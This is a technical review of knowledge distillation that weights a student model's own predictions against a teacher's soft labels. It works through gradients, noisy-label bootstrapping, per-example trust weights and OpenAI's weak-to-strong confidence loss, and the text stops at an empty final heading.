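# Partial Trust in a Teacher: Weighting a Student Model's Own Predictions Against a Teacher's Soft Labels

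## Soft labels, trust weights and their effect on training

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers first used it for compression, because a large model is accurate but expensive to run, and a small student trained on its outputs can be nearly as accurate at a fraction of the cost. They now also use it with other teachers, including human annotators, earlier copies of the student and models weaker than the student. In each case the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. One family of remedies trains the student on a weighted average of the teacher's output and the student's own current prediction.

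### Teachers, students and labels

A hard label gives a single answer to a question, while a soft label gives a probability for every possible answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a picture of a BMW to explain why soft labels are useful. A good image model gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio between the two carries information about which things resemble each other, which the hard label "BMW" omits.

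"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on handwritten digits that shows how much a student can gain from soft labels. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. In another run, the student saw no images of the digit 3 during training, but it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after the researchers tuned one parameter on that set. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

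A network first computes a score for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A language model does this at every position in a text, with the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its vocabulary as the possible answers. Training then lowers a loss, which measures the mismatch between the student's probabilities p and a target t. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

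H(t, p) = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ

For a question with two answers, A and B, suppose the teacher's soft label q gives A a probability of 0.7 and the student's own prediction p gives it 0.2. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is then 1.19. Its minimum for this label is 0.61, which occurs when the student also gives A a probability of 0.7.

That floor is the entropy of the teacher's label, H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The excess over the floor, 0.58 here, is the KL divergence KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which measures how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so KL(p‖q) in the same example is 0.53 instead. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) prove in *ProSelfLC* that lowering the cross-entropy is equivalent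 to lowering KL(t‖p) as long as the target stays fixed. The target may not stay fixed when it includes the student's own prediction.

### Why a teacher can be wrong

Human annotators make mistakes, and some questions have no agreed answer. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) note in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* that people may disagree about the emotion on a face, and that annotators may mark some objects in a photograph and overlook others. Labels that researchers treat as ground truth can be poor too. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked by hand the 275 validation items of FOLIO, a benchmark that pairs English sentences with logical formulas, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of them. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of three language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. For data on which of two chatbot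 replies people prefer, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer and 38.97% in HH-RLHF, both labelled by humans. In such data, a label that looks wrong may only reflect a difference of taste.

The case for using the student's own prediction is that, early in training, it is often better than the label when an image is mislabelled. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network on them. Early in training, the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it memorized the wrong labels.

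A teacher can also be less capable than its student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for humans who must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The students usually outperformed their teachers. The paper measures this with the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the gain it would have made with true labels. But the students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than the teachers' accuracy would justify, which suggests they had copied some of the teachers' errors. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that repeated the experiment on open models, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its errors, has a PGR of 0.

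Even a strong teacher becomes unreliable on text unlike its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, usually with KL(p‖q) as the loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, tested how well teachers continue a student's unfinished answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B reached 60.99% accuracy when it started from scratch, 28.91% when it continued from the first half of a student's answer, and 22.36% when it continued from the first 90%. A second teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, dropped less, from 46.63% to 37.08% at the halfway point.

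The experiment did not have the teachers continue from their own unfinished answers, so some of the loss may come from the length of the text rather than from who wrote it. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reduces that doubt. When the student's answer was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's text got longer, but the pattern was clearly different when the answer was correct. Length alone would not explain this difference.

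### The mixed target

Teachers like these are wrong on some examples and right on many others, which is a reason to let the degree of trust vary from one example x to the next. The common form of the training target is:

target(x) = (1 − w(x))·q(x) + w(x)·own prediction(x)

The trust weight w(x), which lies between 0 and 1, is the student's share of the training target. A weight of 0 gives ordinary distillation, and at 1 the teacher has no influence. Wang and colleagues use the same formula with a hard label for q, and call the weight the "trust score" of the model's prediction. Some papers use their symbol for the teacher's share instead, as Reed and colleagues do with β, which equals 1 − w.

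The student's own prediction can enter in soft form, as the probabilities p, or in hardened form, with all the probability on its most likely answer. In the example that answer is B, and with w = 0.5 the target for A is 0.45 in the soft form and 0.35 in the hardened form. Some papers add two losses instead of mixing two labels. The result is the same because cross-entropy is linear in the target, as *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (2022) notes.

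Two older techniques have nearly the same formula. Label smoothing mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the answers. With two possible answers and a weight of 0.1, a hard label for A becomes 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. Self-distillation trains a model on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, or on those it makes when given extra information. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, interpret it as smoothing that differs by example, so an ambiguous picture can get a softer label than a typical one. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, treat the uniform distribution, a teacher's distribution and the model's own distribution as three options for smoothing a label.

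### What the student's share does

Training changes a network in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the target probabilities sum to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is simply

∂H(t, p)/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class's logit is p − t, the predicted probability minus the target. Hinton and colleagues derive this for soft labels, and Liu and colleagues use it to explain why wrong labels harm training. Suppose the true class is c. If the label is correct, the gradient for c is p_c − 1, which is negative, so training raises c's logit. If the label is wrong, the gradient is p_c, which is positive, so training lowers the logit. As the network learns the correctly labelled examples, their p − t shrinks, and the mislabelled examples come to dominate the gradient.

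With two answers, the log-odds of A, log(p_A/p_B), fully describe the student's prediction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p_A minus the target for A. With the teacher alone, the gradient is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which is negative, so training raises the probability of A. Adding the student's share changes this gradient in one of three ways.

**(a) A soft own prediction, held fixed.** The software treats the copy of p in the target as a constant during each step and refreshes it for the next. The gradient is

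p − (1 − w)q − wp = (1 − w)(p − q)

Including the student's own prediction in the target only weakens the teacher's pull, because the student already matches that prediction. At w = 0.5 the gradient is −0.25. If w is the same for every example, the scheme amounts to a lower learning rate. It changes what the student learns from the data only if w differs between examples, in which case it is equivalent to giving some examples less weight in the loss. If the target instead uses a copy of p that stays frozen throughout training, the first step is identical, but the target for A remains at 0.45 and the student settles there.

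**(b) A hardened own prediction.** Let e be the hard label for the student's chosen answer, B in the example. The gradient is

(1 − w)(p − q) + w(p − e)

The second term pushes the student towards certainty in the answer it already prefers. At w = 0.5 the gradient is −0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.15. The target for A is 0.7(1 − w), which drops below the student's current 0.2 once w exceeds about 0.71, and the student then moves away from the teacher. A less certain student does so at a lower weight. If it gave A 0.4, a weight of 0.43 would be enough, because the second term rounds the 0.4 down to 0 and so discards the student's uncertainty. EleutherAI writes the simplest form of OpenAI's confidence loss for weak teachers as a mixture of this kind.

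**(c) A soft own prediction with gradients flowing through it.** Here the software also differentiates the copy of p inside the target. The student's part of the loss is then the cross-entropy of p with itself, which is its entropy, and the whole loss is (1 − w)H(q, p) + wH(p). The addition is a penalty on entropy, which rewards confident predictions. Pereyra and colleagues give the gradient of entropy with respect to a logit as pᵢ(−log pᵢ − H(p)). For A this is 0.2 × (1.609 − 0.500) = 0.222, so at w = 0.5 the total is −0.25 + 0.111, or about −0.14. (Their own method has the opposite sign: it penalises low entropy, to discourage overconfidence.)

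On the first step (b) and (c) look almost interchangeable. Over many steps, on this example alone, they lead to opposite answers.

| Student's share of the target | Gradient on the log-odds of A at w = 0.5 | Probability of A where the student settles at w = 0.5 | Weight above which the student moves away from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (teacher alone, w = 0) | −0.5 | 0.70 | – |
| (a) Soft, held fixed | −0.25 | 0.70 | never |
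| (b) Hardened | −0.15 | 0.35 | about 0.71 |
| (c) Soft, gradients flowing | about −0.14 | about 0.90 | about 0.69 |

In version (b), the push towards B grows as the student becomes less sure of B. This push balances the teacher's pull at 0.35, so the student keeps its original answer. In version (c), the push falls to zero as the student approaches even odds. The teacher's pull moves the student past that point, and the entropy penalty then pushes it further towards A until it is more certain than the teacher. A real network shares its parameters among all examples, so these end points show the direction of each force but do not predict any one output.

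The same published formula can be implemented as different versions. Reed and colleagues say that their soft loss is equivalent to minimum-entropy regularization, which makes it version (c), but the same line of code gives version (a) if the prediction is held constant. They also warn that too much scepticism about the labels risks producing a "delusional agent". This risk applies to versions (b) and (c), where a student can grow more certain of a wrong answer despite its teacher's label, whereas in version (a) the student can only fail to learn.

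### What sets the weight, and what replaces the label

The formula leaves two choices open, and the schemes differ mainly in how they make them. The first is which signal sets w(x). Nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, so the weight has to depend on something observable, such as the confidence of either model, the training loss on the example, agreement between several predictions, or the result from a program that checks answers. Confidence is the easiest of these to obtain, but its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions that a calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of that time were overconfident. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels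 have confidence well below their accuracy before they begin to memorize the errors. A weight that follows the student's raw confidence would be too high when the student is overconfident and too low when it is underconfident.

Version (a) reduces the weight on the distrusted teacher label without replacing it. Versions (b) and (c) also add a training signal of their own, which helps if the student is right about the example and reinforces its error if it is wrong.

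## Early schemes for noisy labels and fallible teachers

Researchers first used mixed targets to correct for human annotators' mistakes, with the same mixing weight for every example. They later varied the weight according to the example's training loss, the teacher's uncertainty, or whether the teacher's answer matched the true label.

### Bootstrapping with a fixed weight

Reed and colleagues named their method bootstrapping because the student helps produce the labels it learns from. When the student's prediction differs from a label, the label may conflict with the rest of the data, which is a reason to discount it. Better targets should produce a better student, whose predictions can correct more labels.

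The method uses the same weight w for every example, and the target can include the student's own prediction in soft or hardened form. On handwritten digits, the best weights were 0.05 for the soft form and 0.2 for the hard one. The researchers first trained a network on the given labels alone, then added its own predictions once they were fairly good. Later schemes kept some form of this warm-up.

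In the digit experiment, Reed and colleagues corrupted the labels with a fixed rule that changed each digit to one particular other digit, and they varied how often the rule applied. The hard form did nearly as well as a more elaborate method that learned the rule, while the soft form was only slightly better than ordinary training. The ranking was the same on photographs of faces labelled with one of seven emotions, where ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, the soft form 85.6% and the hard form 86.8%.

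The largest gain came in finding people in photographs, where annotators had left some people unmarked. Ordinary training penalises the network for detecting an unmarked person. The hard form reduces that penalty wherever the network gives a person more than 50% probability, and it raised average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 30.9% to 44.6%. An older method that leaves the network's four most confident detections out of the loss reached 44.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from no longer penalising confident detections, and little from the mixture itself. On a task with 200 kinds of object, the average rose only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

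The fixed weight limits what the method can correct. At w = 0.2, a wrong label still makes up at least 80% of the target, and a student that trains for long enough will learn it. A much larger weight would prevent this, but it would also reduce the influence of the correct labels. Reed and colleagues suggested changing the weight during training. Later methods did better with a weight that differs between examples, but they kept the hardened prediction. OpenAI reused the hardened prediction in 2023 for students stronger than their teachers.

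### The training loss as a reliability signal

*Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) kept the bootstrapping formula but set w(x) to the estimated probability that the label of x is wrong. The estimate comes from the training losses alone, so it needs no correctly labelled data.

The loss is informative because networks learn random label errors late. Thousands of correctly labelled dog images change the network's parameters in similar ways, so it soon fits most of them. Other examples don't support the random label "truck" on a dog image, so the network can fit that label only by memorizing the image, which takes longer. For part of training, wrong labels therefore tend to have a high loss and correct ones a low loss.

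After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the method takes three steps:

1. It computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss for every training example and divides by the largest, so that each value ℓ lies between 0 and 1.
2. It fits two overlapping curves to these values, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels.
3. It sets w(x) to the probability that the example's loss belongs to the curve for wrong labels.

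By Bayes' rule, this probability is

w(x) = λ₁f₁(ℓ) / (λ₀f₀(ℓ) + λ₁f₁(ℓ))

where f₀ and f₁ are the curves for correct and wrong labels, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the estimated shares of the two groups. Each curve is a beta distribution, whose height at ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(a−1)(1 − ℓ)^(b−1). The numbers a and b determine its shape. The fitting procedure alternates between two calculations: it assigns each example a probability of belonging to each group, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the mean and variance of each group. Arazo and colleagues stop after at most ten rounds. They chose beta curves because the losses of correct labels pile up near zero, which the symmetrical Gaussian curve fits badly. At 80% noise, the change improved a standard measure of how well the method separates correct from wrong labels by about five points.

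The weight can rise quickly with the loss. Suppose the two groups are equally large, with a = 1 and b = 9 for correct labels and a = b = 4 for wrong ones. At a loss of 0.1, w = 0.03, so the student follows the label almost completely. At a loss of 0.3, w = 0.71, and at a loss of 0.5, w = 0.98, so the student's own prediction almost completely replaces the label.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10. At "80% noise", 80% of the images had a randomly chosen label, which was sometimes correct, so about 72% of all labels were wrong. The table shows percentage accuracy on correctly labelled validation images.

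| Training method | No noise, last epoch | 50% noise, last epoch | 80% noise, last epoch | 80% noise, best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 93.7 | 55.9 | 25.3 | 67.8 |
| Fixed weight of 0.2, hard | 93.8 | 56.4 | 25.7 | 68.0 |
| Weight per example, soft | 93.4 | 57.0 | 27.8 | 67.8 |
| Weight per example, hard | 92.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 71.7 |

At 80% noise, the per-example weight raised the final accuracy of the hard form from 25.7% to 64.2%. Nearly all of this gain came from preventing accuracy from falling late in training. Ordinary training reached 67.8% at its best epoch, before it memorized the wrong labels, and anyone with a correctly labelled validation set could have stopped it there. The gain over stopping early is 3.9 points. On data with no added noise, the method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

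The soft form hardly benefited from the new weights, possibly because the student's loss sets the weight w. If the student drifts slightly towards a wrong label, the loss falls, w falls with it, and the label regains influence. A hardened prediction counters this drift by pulling the student back towards the class it already rates most likely.

Arazo and colleagues got their best results by adding mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. At 80% noise, final accuracy was 46.7% with mixup alone and 86.6% with the combination. The combination also needed a penalty on predicting one class too often, because a student that supplies most of its own targets can make the loss small by giving every image the same answer. At 90% noise the penalty was not enough, and accuracy peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, which is chance level for ten classes. A modified version,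 which gave suspect images less weight in each blend and moved gradually from soft to hard predictions, ended at 68.7% but did worse than the original at lower noise levels.

The loss is a poor signal when errors are easy to learn. If annotators regularly label one kind of jacket "coat", the wrong labels form a pattern that the network can learn as quickly as a correct one. The loss on those images is low, so the method treats their labels as reliable. Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes, has errors of this type, mostly between classes that look alike. The method reached just over 71% accuracy on it, compared with just over 69% for ordinary training and 72.23% for the best earlier method. Arazo and colleagues report that a network already trained on other images fitted the wrong labels within one epoch, which they attribute to the structure of the errors and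 the small learning rate.

Difficult images cause the opposite mistake. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog can have a high loss for as long as a mislabelled one, and the method then replaces its correct label with the student's wrong answer.

### The teacher's uncertainty as a reliability signal

When the teacher is a model, it can estimate its own uncertainty. *In Teacher We Trust* (Shen, Vesdapunt and colleagues, 2016) applied this to pedestrian detection. Shen and colleagues ran each image through the teacher 200 times with random parts of the network switched off (dropout) and measured how much the outputs varied. Where they varied more, the student's loss gave less weight to mismatches with the teacher. Shen and colleagues assumed that teachers are more often confident when they are right. They acknowledged that a teacher can be confident and wrong, but thought the student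 should not disregard it even then.

*Fidelity-Weighted Learning* (Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2017) combines a very large set of cheap, unreliable labels with a small set of true ones, without relying on one model's estimate of its own reliability. The method has three steps.

**Pretraining on weak labels.** A simple program, the weak annotator, labels a large amount of data, and the student trains on all of it. The student learns to represent each example internally as a list of numbers, with similar examples close together, but it also learns the annotator's mistakes.

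The researchers freeze the representation and fit a Gaussian process, which serves as the teacher, to the few examples with true labels. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the known values around it, with a variance that grows with distance from the known points. The teacher then gives every example a label and an uncertainty Σ(x).

**Training on the teacher's labels.** The student trains again, now on the teacher's labels, with the learning rate for each example multiplied by

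exp(−β·Σ(x))

An example with a true label has an uncertainty near zero, so the student takes an almost full step. For examples far from any true label, the step is tiny, and the student stays close to what it learned from the weak labels.

Taking a smaller step has the same effect on the loss gradient as mixing the student's own soft prediction, held fixed, into the target. The method therefore amounts to giving that prediction a trust weight of w(x) = 1 − exp(−β·Σ(x)). With β = 1, an uncertainty Σ(x) of 0.1 gives w = 0.10, and an uncertainty of 2 gives w = 0.86. A small β makes the student copy the Gaussian process, and a very large β leaves it with what it learned from the weak labels.

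Dehghani and colleagues illustrated the method by fitting a curve. The true function was sin(x), with 10 slightly noisy observations. The weak annotator was a different function, 2 sinc(x), which supplied 100 labels. Over ten runs, the average error was 0.84 for a student trained on the weak points alone, 0.55 after further training on the true observations, and 0.41 with the full method.

They then tested it on two practical tasks. In document ranking, the weak annotator was BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. It labelled results for over six million queries per collection, while human judgments covered 250 queries for a news collection (Robust04) and 200 for a web collection (ClueWeb). The other task was classifying the sentiment of tweets. A word list labelled 50 million tweets, and about 11,000 tweets had human labels for training. The scores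 below are mean average precision for ranking and F1 for sentiment, where higher is better.

| Training method | Robust04 | ClueWeb | SemEval-14 tweets | SemEval-15 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator itself | 0.250 | 0.102 | 0.514 | 0.447 |
| True labels only | 0.179 | 0.078 | 0.631 | 0.581 |
| Weak labels only | 0.270 | 0.130 | 0.672 | 0.561 |
| Weak labels, then true labels | 0.281 | 0.135 | 0.708 | 0.644 |
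| Weak labels, then teacher's labels with equal steps | 0.298 | 0.139 | 0.720 | 0.659 |
| Weak labels, then teacher's labels with steps scaled by uncertainty | 0.312 | 0.147 | 0.747 | 0.683 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the step depends on the uncertainty, so comparing them shows the effect of partial trust. Partial trust accounts for a little under half of the gain over the usual recipe of weak labels followed by true ones on Robust04, and more than half on the other three test sets.

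This is good evidence for the weighting, but the uncertainty estimate took some work to get right. With a single Gaussian process, the score on Robust04 was 0.261, lower than with weak labels alone. The results in the table come from splitting the labelled data into clusters, 50 for ranking and 30 for sentiment, and fitting a separate Gaussian process to each. Dehghani and colleagues say they did this for mainly empirical reasons.

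The representation matters too. When the researchers replaced the weakly trained representation with a general-purpose one, the score on Robust04 fell to 0.221. For SemEval-15, the published table lists this variant at 0.695, which would beat the full method. That figure is probably a misprint, because the table's significance marks indicate that the variant did worse than several methods with lower scores. A representation that places an unusual example next to a labelled one will also make the Gaussian process confident about the unusual one, whether or not its answer is right.

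In both practical tasks, β = 1 worked best of the five values tried. On the curve, a larger β was better when only five true observations were available, because the teacher had little data to learn from. A smaller β was better when the weak annotator was the very poor function x + 1. The right amount of trust in the teacher therefore also depends on how good the student's starting point is, which Σ(x) does not measure. Later work also used a small trusted set to estimate how much to trust a much larger source of labels.

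### True labels as a reliability signal

If every training example has a true label, checking the teacher is simple. The teacher is still useful, because its soft labels show how the answers relate to one another. Meng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Teacher-Student Learning*, therefore used this target:

- the teacher's soft label q, if the teacher's most likely answer is correct;
- the true hard label, if it is not.

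Here the true label replaces the student's own prediction in the mixed target, and the weight is always 0 or 1. Meng and colleagues presented this as an improvement on the common practice of averaging soft and true labels in fixed proportions. They argued that averaging distorts the relations between answers even when the teacher is right, and that the proportions need tuning for each task.

They tested the rule on speech recognition using CHiME-3, a collection of sentences recorded in noisy places. The teacher received clean speech, while the student received clean and noisy versions of the same speech. The student's word error rate on real noisy speech was 19.84% after training on true labels and 18.20% after training on the teacher's soft labels. The best of three fixed averages gave 18.37%, slightly worse than the soft labels alone, and the conditional rule gave 16.42%. With a stronger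 teacher, the rule reduced the error from 13.56% to 11.13%. Some of the improvement may come from the training schedule, since the conditional student had already trained on soft labels before it started using the rule.

A second experiment adapted a general speech recogniser to seven individual speakers, using 200 sentences from each. The general recogniser was the teacher, and the student began as a copy of it. The error rate was 13.95% before adaptation, 12.54% with the best fixed average and 12.17% with the conditional rule. Meng and colleagues also found that training only on the examples the teacher got wrong made the student worse, even though it had started out giving the right answers on the others. They attribute this to forgetting and to a training set that no longer represented the speaker's ordinary speech. The student therefore needs targets that preserve what the teacher gets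 right, as well as a signal that identifies the teacher's errors.

The rule also helped without human transcripts. The "true" labels then came from the general recogniser's own transcript, which was likely to be more accurate than the teacher's sound-by-sound guesses because it also used a language model. The error rate fell to 13.21%, compared with 13.55% for the best fixed average.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JetCoRD*, refined the rule with the teacher's confidence. Their models classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce, by the type of particle that caused them. The weight on the teacher's soft label, which corresponds to 1 − w, is

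r(x) = 0, if the teacher is wrong

r(x) = σ(5m), if the teacher is right

where m is the margin, the difference between the teacher's two highest logits, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. A correct teacher with a margin of 0.1 gets a weight of σ(0.5) = 0.62, and one with a margin of 0.6 gets σ(3) = 0.95.

Gao and colleagues write that the weight goes to zero when the teacher is wrong or under-confident, but their formula does this only when the teacher is wrong. A correct teacher's margin cannot be negative, and σ(0) is 0.5, so it always keeps at least half of the full weight, however low its confidence. The weight also rises quickly with the margin. If there are only two answers, a margin of 0.6 corresponds to probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, and the teacher already has 95% of the full weight. Using 2σ(5m) − 1 instead would match the description better, because it gives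 a weight of zero for a tie, 0.24 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.91 for a margin of 0.6.

In practice the margin made little difference, and the refined weight was nearly the same as the simple check for correctness. On the test data, one teacher classified 73.9% of jets correctly and had an average weight of 0.712, which means its weight averaged 0.96 on the jets it got right. The other teacher was 86.1% accurate, and its weight averaged 0.99 on the jets it got right.

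Where the weight is low, the student learns from two other terms. One is the ordinary loss on the true label, which applies to every example. The other pulls the student's internal representation of the jet towards the average representation of its true class, with a strength proportional to 1 − r(x). The method learns a separate overall strength for each class.

None of this changed overall accuracy noticeably. The teachers scored 73.932% and 86.051%, and the students averaged 73.935% and 86.064% over ten runs. Plain distillation with no reliability weight reproduced the teachers' scores exactly to three decimals. The full method did shift accuracy between classes. One type of Higgs boson decay gained 0.80 percentage points, for instance, and another lost 0.75. (These figures replace earlier ones that Gao and colleagues withdrew after finding two errors in their evaluation.)

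This result is weak evidence about the value of the weight, because the student had almost no room to improve. Its only inputs were the teacher's last internal representation and logits. Gao and colleagues trained other classifiers on the same information, and the best of them scored slightly below the teachers. A student with access to the original data could gain more from information about where its teacher is wrong.

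The experiment is more informative about what happens when true labels are unavailable. The finished system mixes the teacher's and student's logits in proportions set by a small network trained to imitate r(x). Gao and colleagues compared this network's output with the teacher's plain confidence. They measured the probability that each signal scores a jet the teacher classified correctly above one it misclassified, where 0.5 is chance. For the first teacher, both signals scored 0.766. For the second, which was well calibrated, the learned signal scored 0.830 and plain confidence 0.886.

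True labels can also help on unlabelled data if a small labelled set shows how confidence relates to correctness. Yeoh (2026), in *From Skeletons to Pixels*, adapts a weight of this type, which Iliopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, to finding strokes in tennis video. The teacher works from the players' body positions and the student from the images. The teacher's weight on a clip is

W = 1 / (1 + p̂(d − 1))

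where p̂ is the estimated probability that the teacher is wrong, and d compares the disagreement between the two models with the student's own errors. A large d means that the student disagrees with the teacher often but makes few mistakes. With p̂ = 0.4 and d = 3, for example, the weight is 0.56. For an unlabelled clip, the method looks up labelled clips on which both models had similar confidence and averages their values of p̂ and d.

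With 100 labelled clips, the student scored 77.0 on a measure of how well the predicted sequence of events matches the real one. The best model trained on images alone scored 59.3, and the best trained on body positions scored 76.7. Yeoh did not test the same student with equal weights, so the contribution of W is unknown. Another method in the same work, which trained the student to copy the teacher's internal representation instead of its answers, scored 83.8.

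## OpenAI's confidence loss for weak teachers

In 2023, OpenAI used hardened predictions again in experiments with students stronger than their teachers. Such a student may already predict the right answer when its teacher gives a wrong one, which strengthens the case for including its own prediction in the training target. For the largest students, their own predictions made up 75% of the target, compared with the 20% that worked best in the first bootstrapping experiments.

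### The experiment and its measure

In these experiments, where a small language model stands in for a human rater, Burns and colleagues followed three steps on each task:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on half of the data, with true labels. This model became the teacher.
2. The teacher labelled the other half, and a larger pretrained model, the student, trained on those labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model trained on true labels, to show how well the student could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

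All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The main tests used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. The teacher's labels were soft.

In terms of these accuracies, the performance gap recovered is

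PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. Another student reached 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher and the student's own ceiling the student closes, so a student with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. PGR is also unstable when that gap is small. If the ceiling is one point above the teacher, an error of half a point in measuring the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

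With plain training on the teacher's labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap on the language tasks even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer.

When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors, sometimes within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment represents. The confidence loss is meant to limit this copying without requiring true labels.

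### The loss

Let q be the teacher's probability of "yes" and p the student's. The loss is

L = (1 − w)·H(q, p) + w·H(p̂, p)

where p̂ is the student's hardened prediction: 1 if p is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues write α for the trust weight w. The mixed target is (1 − w)q + wp̂, which makes the method a form of bootstrapping.

The weight is the same for every example, and the formula includes no estimate of whether the teacher is right about a particular question. The weight starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others.

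The method sets the threshold t for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as "yes". If a student gives "yes" a probability above 0.5 on 24 of 32 questions, the threshold has to rise, perhaps to 0.7, and a prediction of 0.65 becomes a "no". This stops the student from lowering its loss by giving every question the same answer. Arazo and colleagues had used a separate penalty to counter that failure.

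The rule assumes that half of the true answers are "yes", which Burns and colleagues ensured by balancing the datasets. If 80% were "yes", at least 30% of the hardened labels would be wrong. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the right proportion from the teacher's predictions. They also say the balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, which rules out applying it directly to free text. In most of their tests it made little difference, but in a few it helped significantly.

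At these weights, the teacher has little direct power to change an answer. If the student's hardened prediction is "no", the target for "yes" is (1 − w)q, which cannot exceed 0.25 for the largest students or 0.5 for the others. Even with q = 1, training on that example alone cannot raise the student's probability of "yes" above 0.5. With q = 0.9, the target exceeds 0.5 only while w is below 0.44, which for the largest students is the first 12% of training. Training lasted two epochs, so the student has trained on only about a quarter of the examples by then.

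The teacher's labels still matter later, because training on one example can change the model's answers on others. But the arithmetic fits the researchers' explanation of why the method should work. They assume that the large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which question to answer.

### Results on the language tasks

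With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. The researchers had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning to the test tasks is unlikely to explain the gain.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the teacher and student were close in size. Part of this pattern may come from the weight w, because only the largest students were trained with w = 0.75. The published comparison does not separate the effect of a larger student from that of a larger w.

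The confidence loss helped mainly because students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Students agreed with their teachers less often, and most of the drop was on questions the teacher had got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched its teacher's, although it had trained only on the teacher's. The loss also made it less important to stop training at the best point. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, using true labels instead of the teacher's to decide when to stop added about 15 points of PGR under plain training and about 5 with the confidence loss.

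The tasks may have been unusually favourable. The largest models did nearly as well with five correctly answered examples in the prompt as they did after training on thousands of true labels, so their knowledge was easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data probably contained similar questions, which could make the results too optimistic. A model more capable than any human might have knowledge that was never written down in its training data, and that knowledge could be harder to draw out. The photograph experiment suggests that weak teaching can still work in such a case, since its students had not previously been trained on classification. However, it used plain training, so it did not test the confidence loss.

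Other methods worked best outside the language tasks. For chess puzzles, the researchers trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that taught it. For predicting preferences between ChatGPT replies, they first trained the student further on the conversations without the ratings.

### Errors that are easy to copy

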